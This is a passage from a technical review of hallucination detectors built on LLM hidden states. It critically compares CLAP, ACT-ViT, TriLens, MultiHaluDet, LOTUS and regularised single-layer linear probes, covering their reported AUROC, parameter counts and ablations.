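The paper's ablation on Llama-7B gives absolute scores for two of the transfer pairs. It also compares CLAP with simpler ways of using all the layers. One version takes the maximum of each hidden-state entry over the layers. Another projects each hidden state to a smaller size, places the results side by side and applies a linear classifier, with no attention between layers. The AUROC values were:

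| Detector | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over layers | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Concatenation, 128 numbers per layer | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.567 | 0.541 |
| Concatenation, 256 numbers per layer | 0.826 | 0.869 | 0.568 | 0.544 |
| Concatenation, no projection | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| CLAP, one encoder layer | 0.818 | 0.858 | 0.544 | 0.528 |
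| CLAP, two encoder layers | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

On familiar data, every version of concatenation beats both versions of CLAP. Concatenation without projection also beats the last-layer linear probe by a little over one point on both TriviaQA, where the probe scored 0.820, and Natural Questions, where it scored 0.859. So the extra layers seem to add some information here, but attention isn't needed to use it.

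The case for attention therefore depends on how well CLAP transfers. Suresh and colleagues conclude that CLAP with two encoder layers provides "significant gains" over concatenation with 256 numbers per layer. The gains are 0.6 and 1.4 points, while the standard deviations over three training runs range from 1.0 to 2.6 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. With one encoder layer, CLAP transfers worse than concatenation.

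These detectors would also be of little use on questions about cities, where they score between 0.51 and 0.58. However, transfer depends heavily on the language model. On Gemma-2B, CLAP reached 0.790 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on cities, compared with 0.723 for the probe that averages over tokens at one position. This is the best evidence that CLAP transfers, but it comes from one pair of datasets, and the standard deviations are around four points.

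The size of the projection hardly affects CLAP's performance. On Llama-7B and TriviaQA, its validation AUROC stays between 0.838 and 0.844 whether each layer keeps 128 numbers or all 4,096. The information CLAP uses from a hidden state therefore seems to fit into a small number of dimensions. The paper does not show which layers CLAP relies on. Removing a third of the layers at a time, as in ICR Probe's experiment, would help to answer this.

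### How large CLAP is

The paper's text reports "only 15K parameters" for CLAP on a language model with two billion, but an appendix in the published workshop version lists 930,000 for the same model. The 15K figure can't be right, because Gemma-2B's hidden states have 2,048 entries and the projection alone needs 2,048 × 128, or about 262,000, weights.

For Llama-7B with one encoder layer, that version gives both 862,000 and 826,000 parameters, probably because someone swapped two digits. The larger number fits better with the Gemma-2B total. Subtracting the projection from that total leaves 668,000 parameters, or 334,000 for each of two encoder layers, and adding one such layer to Llama-7B's projection gives about 858,000. CLAP is therefore roughly as large as SAPLMA, so its small lead over the nonlinear probe can't come from a much bigger network.

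The comparison with concatenation contains another error. The paper lists 16.9 million parameters for the concatenation detector without projection and says that CLAP needs less memory. But a linear classifier needs one weight per input, and 32 layers of 4,096 numbers make only 131,072 inputs. The detector would have 16.9 million parameters if it included a 4,096 × 4,096 projection. The published version also lists only 140,000 operations per answer for this detector, too few to use 16.9 million weights. If the detector really has no projection, it is several times smaller than CLAP, needs far less computation and scores higher on familiar data.

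CLAP still takes little compute in absolute terms. With two encoder layers, it needs about 40 million operations per answer, less than 0.3% of what a model with seven billion parameters needs to generate one token.

### Fixed layer weights in a 2025 thesis

Layers can also have learned weights that stay the same for every answer. Preiß (2025) built such a detector in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. A small network, shared by all layers, encodes each hidden state. One version concatenates the encoded layers and applies a linear classifier, much like the concatenation in CLAP's ablation. A second version first calculates the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between every pair of encoded layers. The linear classifier's weights are fixed after training, although the abstract describes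 the weighting as dynamic.

Preiß used a different task from CLAP's, giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question with a prewritten answer and asking whether the answer was true. A wrong verdict counted as a hallucination. The questions came from HaluEval, TruthfulQA and ReFact. ReFact is a set of science answers from Reddit in which false versions contain small, well-hidden errors.

The thesis reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged verdicts that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong verdicts that the detector flags). Averaged over the benchmarks used for training, F1 was 0.72 for the cosine version and 0.71 for the simpler version, against 0.68 for a last-layer probe and 0.66 for a middle-layer probe. The cosine version scored 0.82 on HaluEval when Preiß selected it from 130 variants, but he compared the variants by their test scores. In later runs on HaluEval it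 scored 0.79, no better than the simpler version.

F1 has no fixed value for guessing. A detector that flags every verdict has full recall, and its precision equals the share of wrong verdicts, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Setting this beside the results of the simpler version changes how they look:

| Trained on | ReFact | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFact | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| HaluEval | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
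| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Flagging every verdict | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The first and last rows are identical, so the detector trained on ReFact almost certainly learned to flag everything. Preiß kept only this one of ten training runs because the other nine had an F1 of zero on validation data. The detectors trained on HaluEval and TruthfulQA learned something, but on unfamiliar benchmarks they score lower than a detector that flags everything. F1 depends on the threshold, so they may still rank verdicts better than chance, which AUROC would measure.

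The same calculation helps when comparing results across language models. On TruthfulQA, the simpler version scores 0.72 with Llama-3.2-1B and 0.71 with Llama-3.3-70B. Flagging every answer would score 0.72 for the small model, because it is often wrong, but only 0.38 for the large one. The detector therefore beats this baseline by about 0.33 on the large model and only matches it on the small one, although its two scores are nearly equal.

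Preiß then tried to improve transfer by training on two benchmarks in turn, sometimes freezing the layer weights after the first. Preiß writes in the abstract that this reduced the loss on other benchmarks, but reports no large effect in the discussion. Average F1 outside the final training benchmark rose from 0.43 to 0.47 for the simpler version and fell from 0.44 to 0.39 for the cosine version. Freezing the layer weights did not change the simpler version's average and raised the cosine version's to 0.41.

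Even the rise is partly an artefact, because this average includes the benchmark used first. The simpler version scored 0.36 on HaluEval after training on TruthfulQA alone and 0.50 after training on HaluEval and then TruthfulQA, but that gain comes from having already trained on HaluEval rather than from transfer. On ReFact, which neither stage had included, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.48 when TruthfulQA came last and from 0.55 to 0.57 when HaluEval did.

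## Detectors that read whole activation tensors or entropy curves

CLAP follows one token through the layers. ACT-ViT (Bar-Shalom et al., NeurIPS 2025) reads the hidden states of every answer token at every layer, a grid called the activation tensor. TriLens (June 2026) reduces each layer to three numbers. A detector that reads the whole tensor can find evidence wherever it occurs, but it has far more inputs than training examples and may learn accidental patterns. Keeping only a few numbers per layer makes the detector easier to train, provided its designers chose the right ones.

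### ACT-ViT: the grid as an image

ACT-ViT first shrinks the grid by max pooling. It divides the layers into eight groups and, for each token and each entry of the hidden-state vector, keeps only the largest value in the group. In a 32-layer model, each group has four layers. If an entry has the values 0.2, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4 in those layers, only 0.9 remains. Pooling discards the order of the layers within a group, as well as large negative values. The pooled grid has 8 × 100 cells, with one column for each of up to 100 token positions, and each cell still holds thousands of numbers.

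A learned matrix, the adapter, then converts each cell's vector to a shorter one. Every language model needs its own adapter because the entries of a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Reordering them, together with the matching weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. All the language models share one vision transformer. It cuts the grid into patches, adds vectors that mark their positions, applies attention across them and outputs a score for whether the answer is correct.

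The image analogy works better here than in Factoscope, because ACT-ViT's rows and columns are layers and tokens, which both have a natural order.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the detector on answers that three language models had generated for five datasets, which makes 15 combinations. They labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and generally used 10,000 answers for training and 10,000 for testing. Their baseline is stronger than most. They trained a logistic regression at every layer for each of six token positions, the first three and the last three, and used validation data to choose among them. The AUROC values, averaged over the five datasets, were:

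| Detector | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-layer probe | 0.798 | 0.817 | 0.859 | 0.825 |
| Ordinary network on the pooled grid | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.836 | 0.792 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on one combination | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.855 |

The full version of ACT-ViT beats the best-layer probe by 3.1 points on average. When ACT-ViT is trained on the same data as the probe, its average lead falls to about 1.9 points, and it loses to the probe in four of the 15 combinations. The ordinary network does worse than the probe, although it receives the same pooled grid as ACT-ViT. With 3.3 million inputs and at most 10,000 training answers, it probably overfits.

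The gain of 1.9 points also includes the effect of reading more tokens. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, ACT-ViT scored 0.843, while Orgad and colleagues' single-layer probe scored 0.85 by reading the token that contains the answer. The experiments were not identical, since probes at the last token scored 0.71 in one and 0.77 in the other. Still, finding the right token could explain the whole gain on this dataset. A practical advantage of ACT-ViT is that it doesn't need a second model to find that token.

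Testing a vision transformer that reads all the tokens at one layer would separate the two effects. The published ablation instead varies the resolution of the grid, and even its coarse 4 × 20 grid combines information from every layer. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5, that grid gave an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.88 for the standard grid and 0.81 for the probe.

### Transfer and storage

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, then tested it on the one left out, which they call an unseen dataset. It beat the best baseline that uses output probabilities in 13 of 15 cases. But the training data still contained the other two models' answers to questions from the same dataset, so the type of question was familiar. A stricter test would leave the dataset out for all three models. The researchers write that standard probes cannot be tested on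 unseen datasets, but Orgad and colleagues had already moved single-layer probes between datasets. A probe trained on the same model's other four datasets would have been the natural baseline. In another test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues adjusted only the adapter, using some labelled answers from the left-out combination. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, ACT-ViT needed only 1,000 such answers to beat a probe trained on 10,000.

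ACT-ViT can also adapt to a new language model. The researchers trained it on two models, then froze the vision transformer and trained only a new adapter on labelled answers from a third model. It beat the earlier methods in 13 of 15 cases, and its average lead across all 15 was 2.1 points.

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* did not find the reported benefit of training on several models together. Joint training lowered ACT-ViT's AUROC in all four comparisons, by 2.2 to 5.1 points. The paper calculated AUROC within each question, so a detector that only recognises hard questions would score 0.5. ACT-ViT scored between 0.785 and 0.835, which means it can distinguish correct from false answers to the same question.

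ACT-ViT takes about 10 microseconds to classify an answer once the pooled grid is ready, and training on all 15 combinations took less than three hours on one GPU. Storage is a larger burden, because the pooled grids for 99,600 TriviaQA answers take up 532 to 608 GB with the standard 100 token positions, or 106 to 122 GB with 20.

### Five probes on 15,000 activation tensors

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, kept the full grid of layers and tokens without pooling. They had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions from SQuAD v2, in which some passages do not contain the answer, and saved 32 layers × 96 tokens × 4,096 numbers for each response. Each tensor takes up 25 MB, so 15,000 need about 380 GB. The reported split of 10,500 responses for training and development and 5,000 for testing adds up to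 15,500, not 15,000, so one of the figures must be wrong.

Another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, labeled the answers by judging whether the passage supported each one. The researchers also made a second set of labels from word matching, sentence similarity and a list of phrases such as "not stated", but they trained the probes on Mistral's labels. The probes therefore learn to predict a fairly small model's labels, including its mistakes.

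The five probes combine the cells of the grid in different ways:

| Probe | Method | Test AUROC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Averages all layers and tokens | 0.744 | 1.7 ms |
| M1 | Averages the tokens in each layer, then adds up one score per layer | 0.807 | 1.6 ms |
| M2 | Applies attention to all 3,072 cells together | 0.849 | 6.7 ms |
| M3 | Applies attention to the tokens within each layer, then to the layers | 0.858 | 4.0 ms |
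| M4 | Applies attention to the layers at each token, then to the tokens | 0.829 | 4.7 ms |

M2 scored slightly higher than M3 in cross-validation (0.852 compared with 0.849), so neither is clearly better. Their running times are negligible compared with the 4.3 seconds LLaMA-2-7B takes to generate an answer.

Keeping the layers separate, as M1 does, adds 6.3 points to M0's score, and M3's more detailed use of the tokens adds another 5.0. The first gain doesn't show that many layers are necessary, because a single good layer might match M1 and the study has no single-layer probe. Its other baselines compare the texts themselves and score between 0.41 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Reversing their scores would give 0.58 to 0.59, so it is doubtful that the scores were set up in the right direction.

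The probe may also use answer length as a cue. The researchers pad short answers with zeros to 96 positions, and their formulas for M0 and M1 average over all 96. Unless the code skips the zeros, the average for a 12-token answer is one eighth of the average over its real tokens alone, so the probe can estimate answer length from the vector's magnitude. This matters if refusals, which count as correct on unanswerable questions, differ in length from invented answers.

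Salehmohamed and colleagues conclude from M1 that deeper layers carry a stronger signal than early ones, but they give no score for any layer. They say they examined M1's layer weights or attention scores, although M1, as defined, has neither and only adds up the layer scores. Their conclusion is therefore much weaker evidence than Azaria and Mitchell's accuracies for individual layers, which were highest in the middle of Llama-2-7b. Salehmohamed and colleagues also tested only one model on one dataset and did not test transfer.

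### TriLens: three entropies per layer

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the possible tokens. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) had already tracked the entropy of logit-lens predictions through the layers to study how models compute, and cites earlier work that used similar measures to separate truthful from deceptive text. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, turn it into a hallucination detector. Factoscope also uses the logit lens but keeps ranks and leading tokens, while TriLens keeps only the entropy:

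H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Suppose that, at one layer, the lens gives "Stanley" a probability of 0.7, "Steven" 0.2 and "Ridley" 0.1. Then

H = 0.7 · 0.357 + 0.2 · 1.609 + 0.1 · 2.303 = 0.80

The entropy would be 1.10 if the three names were equally likely and 0 if one were certain. Swapping the probabilities of "Stanley" and "Steven" leaves it at 0.80, so entropy measures how certain the model is but not whether its prediction is right. A detector based on entropy could miss errors that the model makes with confidence.

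TriLens calculates this value for the attention output a(l), the feed-forward output m(l) and the hidden state x(l) at every layer. A model with L layers therefore gives 3L numbers, from 84 for Qwen2.5-7B to 126 for Gemma-2-9B. TriLens feeds them to a small classifier network with the same hidden layers as ICR Probe.

Reading a(l) and m(l) through the lens is unusual, because neither is a full hidden state and the model never makes a prediction from either alone. The lens also normalises the size of each vector, so a block that adds almost nothing to the residual stream can have the same entropy as one that dominates the layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that even for full hidden states, the lens's top prediction in BLOOM and OPT-125M was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. Low entropy in those layers would be weak evidence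 that the model is confident in an answer.

### What the entropies detect

Yang and colleagues fed three language models paired examples of existing answers, half correct and half false, rather than having the models generate their own. For HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, they used the datasets' own labels. The SQuAD 2.0 labels mark whether the passage answers the question, so TriLens may have learned to recognise unanswerable questions in that dataset.

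TriLens reached an average AUROC of 0.909 across the three models and four datasets, compared with 0.788 for ICR Probe and 0.767 for SAPLMA. It scored highest in 11 of the 12 tests, and SAPLMA scored highest in the other, TriviaQA with Qwen2.5. The paper gives no layer number for SAPLMA.

The lead over ICR Probe may not come from a test on the same data. The four ICR Probe scores on Gemma-2-9B match those in Zhang and colleagues' paper to four decimal places, as do all 12 ICR Probe scores in an appendix table, which are labeled as reruns in the caption. New random splits would be unlikely to reproduce so many scores exactly. If the scores came from the older paper, the two detectors were tested on different answers, and the 12-point gap could be partly due to easier data.

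Comparisons within TriLens avoid this problem. The next table gives AUROC for the entropy of the hidden state at the best single layer, for the same entropy at all layers, and for all three entropies at all layers. The last two columns use a linear classifier:

| Datasets | Best layer | Hidden state, all layers | Three entropies, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.716 | 0.818 | 0.880 |
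| HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 0.795 | 0.809 | 0.876 |

Reading every layer adds ten points on the first pair of datasets but hardly more than one on the second pair, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. On those two, the best single layer is always the last or second-to-last, where the entropy is close to ordinary uncertainty about the next token. For Llama-3 on TriviaQA, the last layer alone scores 0.834 and all 32 layers score 0.839. A baseline in the paper that averages the output entropy over the answer scores 0.593 in the same test, which suggests that the choice of token matters far more here than the number of layers.

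The larger gain on HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 is harder to interpret. For Gemma-2, the best single layers on these datasets are the second and third of 42. Hidden states this early in the network still depend strongly on the input token, so the detector may be picking up differences in wording between the correct and false texts. Tests would have to rule out this benchmark shortcut before the gain could count as evidence about how errors form.

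Adding the attention and feed-forward entropies raises the linear classifier's average score from 0.814 to 0.878. Repeating the hidden-state entropy three times made no difference, so the gain doesn't come only from having more inputs. A nonlinear network scored 0.853 on all three curves compressed back to L numbers, compared with 0.817 on the hidden-state curve alone. In the same experiment, however, full TriLens with its usual kind of network scored 0.869, four points below the main result of 0.909. The paper doesn't explain this difference, so the contribution of the three entropies is better supported than the exact score.

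TriLens also did well when Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. It averaged 0.848, compared with 0.738 for ICR Probe and 0.678 for SAPLMA. Relative to in-domain tests, TriLens lost 5.9 points, ICR Probe 8.7 and SAPLMA 10.0. The in-domain average listed for ICR Probe, 0.825, again equals Zhang and colleagues' figure for Gemma-2, so these baselines may also come from different data.

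The classifier is tiny, but its inputs take a lot of computation. For Llama-3-8B, applying a vocabulary matrix with about 128,000 rows 96 times takes roughly 50 billion multiplications per token, more than six times the model's ordinary computation. Discarding each prediction once its entropy is known keeps memory use low but doesn't reduce this work. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which uses entropy to detect prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, reads only eight evenly spaced layers because its researchers expected the signal at every layer to be largely redundant. Testing TriLens with only eight layers would be simple and could remove most of the computation.

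### MultiHaluDet: summary statistics and an ensemble

MultiHaluDet (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) has the highest scores. It samples the hidden state at 32 depths and keeps statistics of each sample, such as its length, mean, standard deviation, largest values and share of entries near zero. None of these statistics depends on the order of the entries, so two hidden states with the same entries in a different order get the same values for them. MultiHaluDet also uses features of the final prediction, including its entropy and leading probabilities.

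The classifier is large. Its first stage is a network with six transformer layers that processes the 32 sets of statistics. Alvi and colleagues train five copies of this network, each on four fifths of the training data, and use each copy to compute representations of the remaining fifth. Six further classifiers, including random forests and a support vector machine, take these representations as input, and a logistic regression combines their predictions. This procedure, called out-of-fold stacking, ensures that the second stage learns only from representations of examples that the network computing them was not trained on.

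For test answers, the method averages the representations from the five networks. This is risky because separately trained networks can arrange the same information differently, so entry 7 in one may be unrelated to entry 7 in another. Averaging their predicted probabilities would avoid this problem.

MultiHaluDet reached an AUROC of 0.984 with Mistral-7B and 0.986 with LLaMA2-7B on HaluEval, and 0.983 with both models on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA result is much less impressive because every correct answer is the dataset's reference answer, while every false one was written by Gemma-2-2B. A detector could score well by distinguishing short reference answers from sentences in Gemma's style, without any information about whether Mistral or LLaMA2 could answer correctly. HaluEval also supplies both the correct and the false answers in advance.

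A last-layer probe should easily detect a difference in style, yet the paper reports scores of only 0.841 and 0.800 for SAPLMA on TriviaQA. Either the style cue is weaker than it looks or the baseline scores come from other data. Training SAPLMA and a text-only classifier on these same pairs would show which explanation is right.

The ablations help to divide up the gain:

| Version | Average AUROC | Change |
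|---|---|---|
| Full MultiHaluDet | 0.984 | |
| Final layer only | 0.931 | −0.052 |
| Without attention at several scales | 0.914 | −0.070 |
| Without out-of-fold stacking | 0.884 | −0.100 |
| SAPLMA at the last layer | 0.851 | −0.133 |

The version that uses only the final layer still beats SAPLMA by 8.0 points, more than the 5.2 points that the other layers add. Most of the lead over SAPLMA thus comes from the other features and the larger classifier, or from differences in the data. Removing the stacking hurts performance even more than removing the other layers, but Alvi and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting in the second stage, so the test doesn't show how well one properly trained network would do without the ensemble.

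Alvi and colleagues also translated the data with another language model. On HaluEval with Mistral-7B, AUROC was 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. The questions and false answers are the same in each language, so these results can't replace a test on another dataset. The paper doesn't include such a test or report the running time of the five networks and six classifiers.

### Comparisons that change only the layers

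*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* provides the cleanest test of extra layers, although the researchers ran the experiment for another purpose. The paper introduces LOTUS, which uses hidden states from nine middle layers for a generated answer. For every hidden-state entry at each layer, LOTUS records the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles over the tokens, along with percentiles of the change to the next layer. It compresses these to 896 numbers and classifies them with a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees.

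To check the compression method, the researchers also built a version that takes its 896 numbers from the best single layer and uses the same classifier. Its parameter count implies that it keeps the change to the next layer, so strictly speaking it reads two. The results, with question-level splits, were:

| Model | Dataset | Best layer | Nine layers | ACT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.854 |
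| | TyDiQA-GP | 0.865 | 0.878 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.891 |
| | TyDiQA-GP | 0.831 | 0.825 | 0.794 |

Using nine layers instead of one adds an average of 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The single-layer version also beats ACT-ViT by an average of 2.5 points, but these two datasets are small, and ACT-ViT does better than LOTUS on the much larger TriviaQA. The single-layer figures may be slightly high if the researchers chose the best layer by its test score.

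Set beside this result, the larger gains of the other designs all come with a second change:

| Detector | Closest single-layer comparison | Gain in points | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | Best layer, same classifier | 0.1 | Almost nothing |
| ACT-ViT, one combination | Best-layer probe | 1.9 | Tokens and classifier |
| MultiHaluDet | Its own final-layer version | 5.2 | The final layer may not be the best |
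| TriLens, hidden state only | Best layer's entropy | 5.8 | One number becomes a trained combination |
| SQuAD v2 probes | None | | |

Extra layers help compact features more, as they did for ICR Probe, because each layer supplies so little information. LOTUS already keeps hundreds of numbers from one layer, so it has little to gain from adding others.

A separate set of LOTUS tests also measured how well a detector can do without using any layers. For Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, a linear classifier using the maximum of each entry over the answer's tokens scored 0.823 with the starting vectors x(0), which depend only on which tokens the answer contains. It scored 0.875 with the best layer. On TyDiQA-GP, it scored 0.765 and 0.882. So on TruthfulQA, most of the detector's advantage over guessing was available from the words of the answer before the model had processed them.

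## A controlled comparison with single-layer linear probes

Most of the comparisons so far changed the classifier or the choice of tokens along with the number of layers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, published in August 2026, Jungseob Lee, Jaehyung Seo and Heuiseok Lim held more of these factors constant. They ran three language models on three datasets, saved the hidden state of each text's last token at every layer, and trained a range of detectors on these states. A regularised linear probe at one well-chosen layer beat nearly all of them.

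Lee and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three datasets of paired examples: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogue part of HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848), which contains conversations whose replies should stick to a source text. Most of the scores below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset. For most detectors, they used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth and repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing.

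### The mean shift

A linear probe gives a hidden state x the score w · x + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A very simple choice of w is the difference between the average hidden state of the false answers and that of the correct ones:

δ = μ(false) − μ(correct)

This difference is the mean shift. A probe with w = δ ranks answers by how far they lie along the line from the average correct answer to the average false one. At the best layer, linear classifiers with access to different parts of the hidden state had these scores:

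| Directions available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four others | 0.891 |
| All, without regularisation | 0.928 |
| All, with regularisation | 0.952 |
| All except the mean shift | 0.499 |

The mean shift alone accounts for 78% of the unregularised classifier's improvement over guessing. Lee and colleagues conclude that the shift is necessary for detection but not sufficient.

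The other directions are worthless by themselves, yet they add almost 12 points to the mean shift. A toy example with two numbers per hidden state shows how this can happen. Let two correct answers have the hidden states (0, 0) and (2, 2), and two false ones (1, 0) and (3, 2). The mean shift is (1, 0), so it uses only the first number, which ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The second number alone is no better than guessing. But the first minus the second is 1 for both false answers and 0 for both correct ones, which separates them perfectly. This works because the second number measures the noise in the first, so a probe can subtract it.

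The fall to 0.499 reveals little about language models, because it follows almost entirely from the definition of δ. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if the classes have equal means. Removing δ from every hidden state makes the means equal, so a linear classifier was bound to fail on any dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the proof covers losses such as the one used in logistic regression, but not AUROC. For example, if four false answers score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and every correct answer scores 0, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. The test also doesn't show whether a nonlinear classifier could still separate the answers.

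Removing the direction that a trained probe uses, by contrast, can leave other predictive information in place. In the toy example, the best probe has the weights (1, −1), and removing that direction leaves the sum of the two numbers, which has an AUROC of 0.75. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found the same problem in small models trained on tasks such as tracking brackets. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

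Probes that use only some of the entries in a hidden state give a better sign of how the evidence is arranged. A probe with 100 randomly chosen entries, out of roughly 4,000, reached 0.840, slightly more than the mean shift computed from all of them. With 200 selected entries, it reached 0.933. If one layer already holds the same evidence in so many entries, other layers are less likely to add much.

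The central figure of 0.834 is somewhat uncertain. Another table in the paper lists a mean-difference probe at 0.893 on TruthfulQA, where the mean-shift projection averages only 0.818. The paper doesn't explain how the two methods differ.

### Estimating covariance in 4,000 dimensions

To subtract noise, a probe has to know which entries vary together. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this information from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of entries varies within a class, and sets

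w = Σ⁻¹ · δ

For hidden states with 4,096 entries, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values. Four fifths of TruthfulQA is about 3,300 examples, fewer than the number of entries in any of the three models' hidden states, so the estimate of Σ has no inverse.

Having slightly more examples than entries is hardly better. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a standard result about random matrices. If the entries are independent and each has a true variance of 1, then with n examples and d entries, the estimated variances along the matrix's main directions spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² instead of all being 1. For FaithDial, with about 4,700 training examples and 4,096 entries, the range is roughly 0.004 to 3.7. Inverting the matrix turns 0.004 into about 240, so LDA puts very large weight on directions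 whose variance looks small only by chance.

Shrinkage reduces this error by blending the estimated matrix with a much simpler one. With shrinkage, LDA reached an AUROC of 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between the mean shift (0.834) and the regularised probe (0.952). Lee and colleagues infer that most of the gap reflects the difficulty of estimating covariance, not nonlinear structure. But the mean-shift score ignores covariance altogether, so LDA's improvement over it shows only that covariance is useful. To show that covariance is hard to estimate, they would also need to compare these results with LDA without shrinkage, which is missing. The gap could not have been evidence of nonlinear structure, because the mean shift and the regularised probe are both linear.

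L2 regularisation avoids estimating Σ. It adds a penalty for large weights to the usual loss of logistic regression. In the standard notation, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is 1 for a false answer and −1 for a correct one, and the sum runs over the training examples. A smaller C makes the penalty count for more, which stops the probe from relying on a few weights fitted to noise. Lee and colleagues found C = 0.001 best on all three datasets. A common default is 1.

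On the instruction-tuned models, changing C from 1 to 0.001 raised the best-layer probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957. On the base models, the main decomposition shows a gain of 2.4 points over an unregularised probe. However, another table gives the unregularised probe 0.950, which would reduce the gain to 0.2 points. If the larger figures are right, changing one setting of a linear probe improves it by about as much as the average gains reported for ICR Probe (2.5 points over SAPLMA) and ACT-ViT (1.9 points over a best-layer probe with equal training data).

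How a nonlinear baseline is trained matters too. SAPLMA's network scored 0.919 at the best layer. A network with one layer of 256 units and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, scored 0.952 at the same layer. A detector's three-point lead over SAPLMA on such data may therefore come from better training.

### CLAP, fixed layers and averages

The following scores come from the same saved hidden states:

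| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, linear | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Middle layer, linear | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Average of linear probes at all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Best layer, linear | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

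CLAP, which applies attention across the layers, beats the last-layer probe by 1.0 point, close to the 1.3 points that Suresh and colleagues found on generated answers. But a probe at the middle layer, which requires no search over layers, beats CLAP by 1.3 points, and a probe at the best layer beats it by 2.4. The original comparison with last-layer probes made CLAP look more useful than it was, at least on data like these.

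The size of CLAP's deficit is less certain than its direction. Lee and colleagues used CLAP's official code, which includes position vectors for the layers, but tested it with three-fold cross-validation, so CLAP trained on two thirds of the data and the linear probes on four fifths. They also chose C for the linear probes by trying several values on these datasets, but describe no similar search for CLAP. On HaluEval, by far the largest dataset, CLAP comes within 0.1 points of the probe on the middle layer and 0.8 points of the probe on the best layer.

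*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found little benefit from giving a linear probe every layer. It compared probes on the concatenated hidden states of all layers with probes on a single layer, 80% of the way through the network. The linear probes performed similarly. When the probes were small nonlinear networks, the single-layer probe did better on both datasets of one of the tasks.

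### LayerMix

The best-layer probe has an unfair advantage, because Lee and colleagues picked its layer by looking at the test results. A user can't do that. LayerMix, their own method, chooses layers from the training data in three steps:

1. Train a regularised linear probe at every layer and measure its AUROC by cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
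3. Retrain a probe at each of these layers on all the training data and average the five predicted probabilities.

For a new answer, the risk score is

p(x) = ⅕ · Σ f_l(x(l))

where f_l is the probe at layer l and the sum runs over the five chosen layers. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, these were layers 17 to 21. Scoring every layer and training the final probes took about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

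LayerMix gains only 0.002 over the best layer, and the gain is statistically significant in six of the nine conditions. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of five probes have equal variance and pairwise correlations of 0.9, averaging the probes leaves 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 92% of the variance. If the errors were independent, 20% would remain.

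Selecting five layers for diversity did not help. The average score was 0.944, the same as when averaging all layers. The quality of the chosen layers mattered more than their variety, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that distant layers hold separate evidence of an error.

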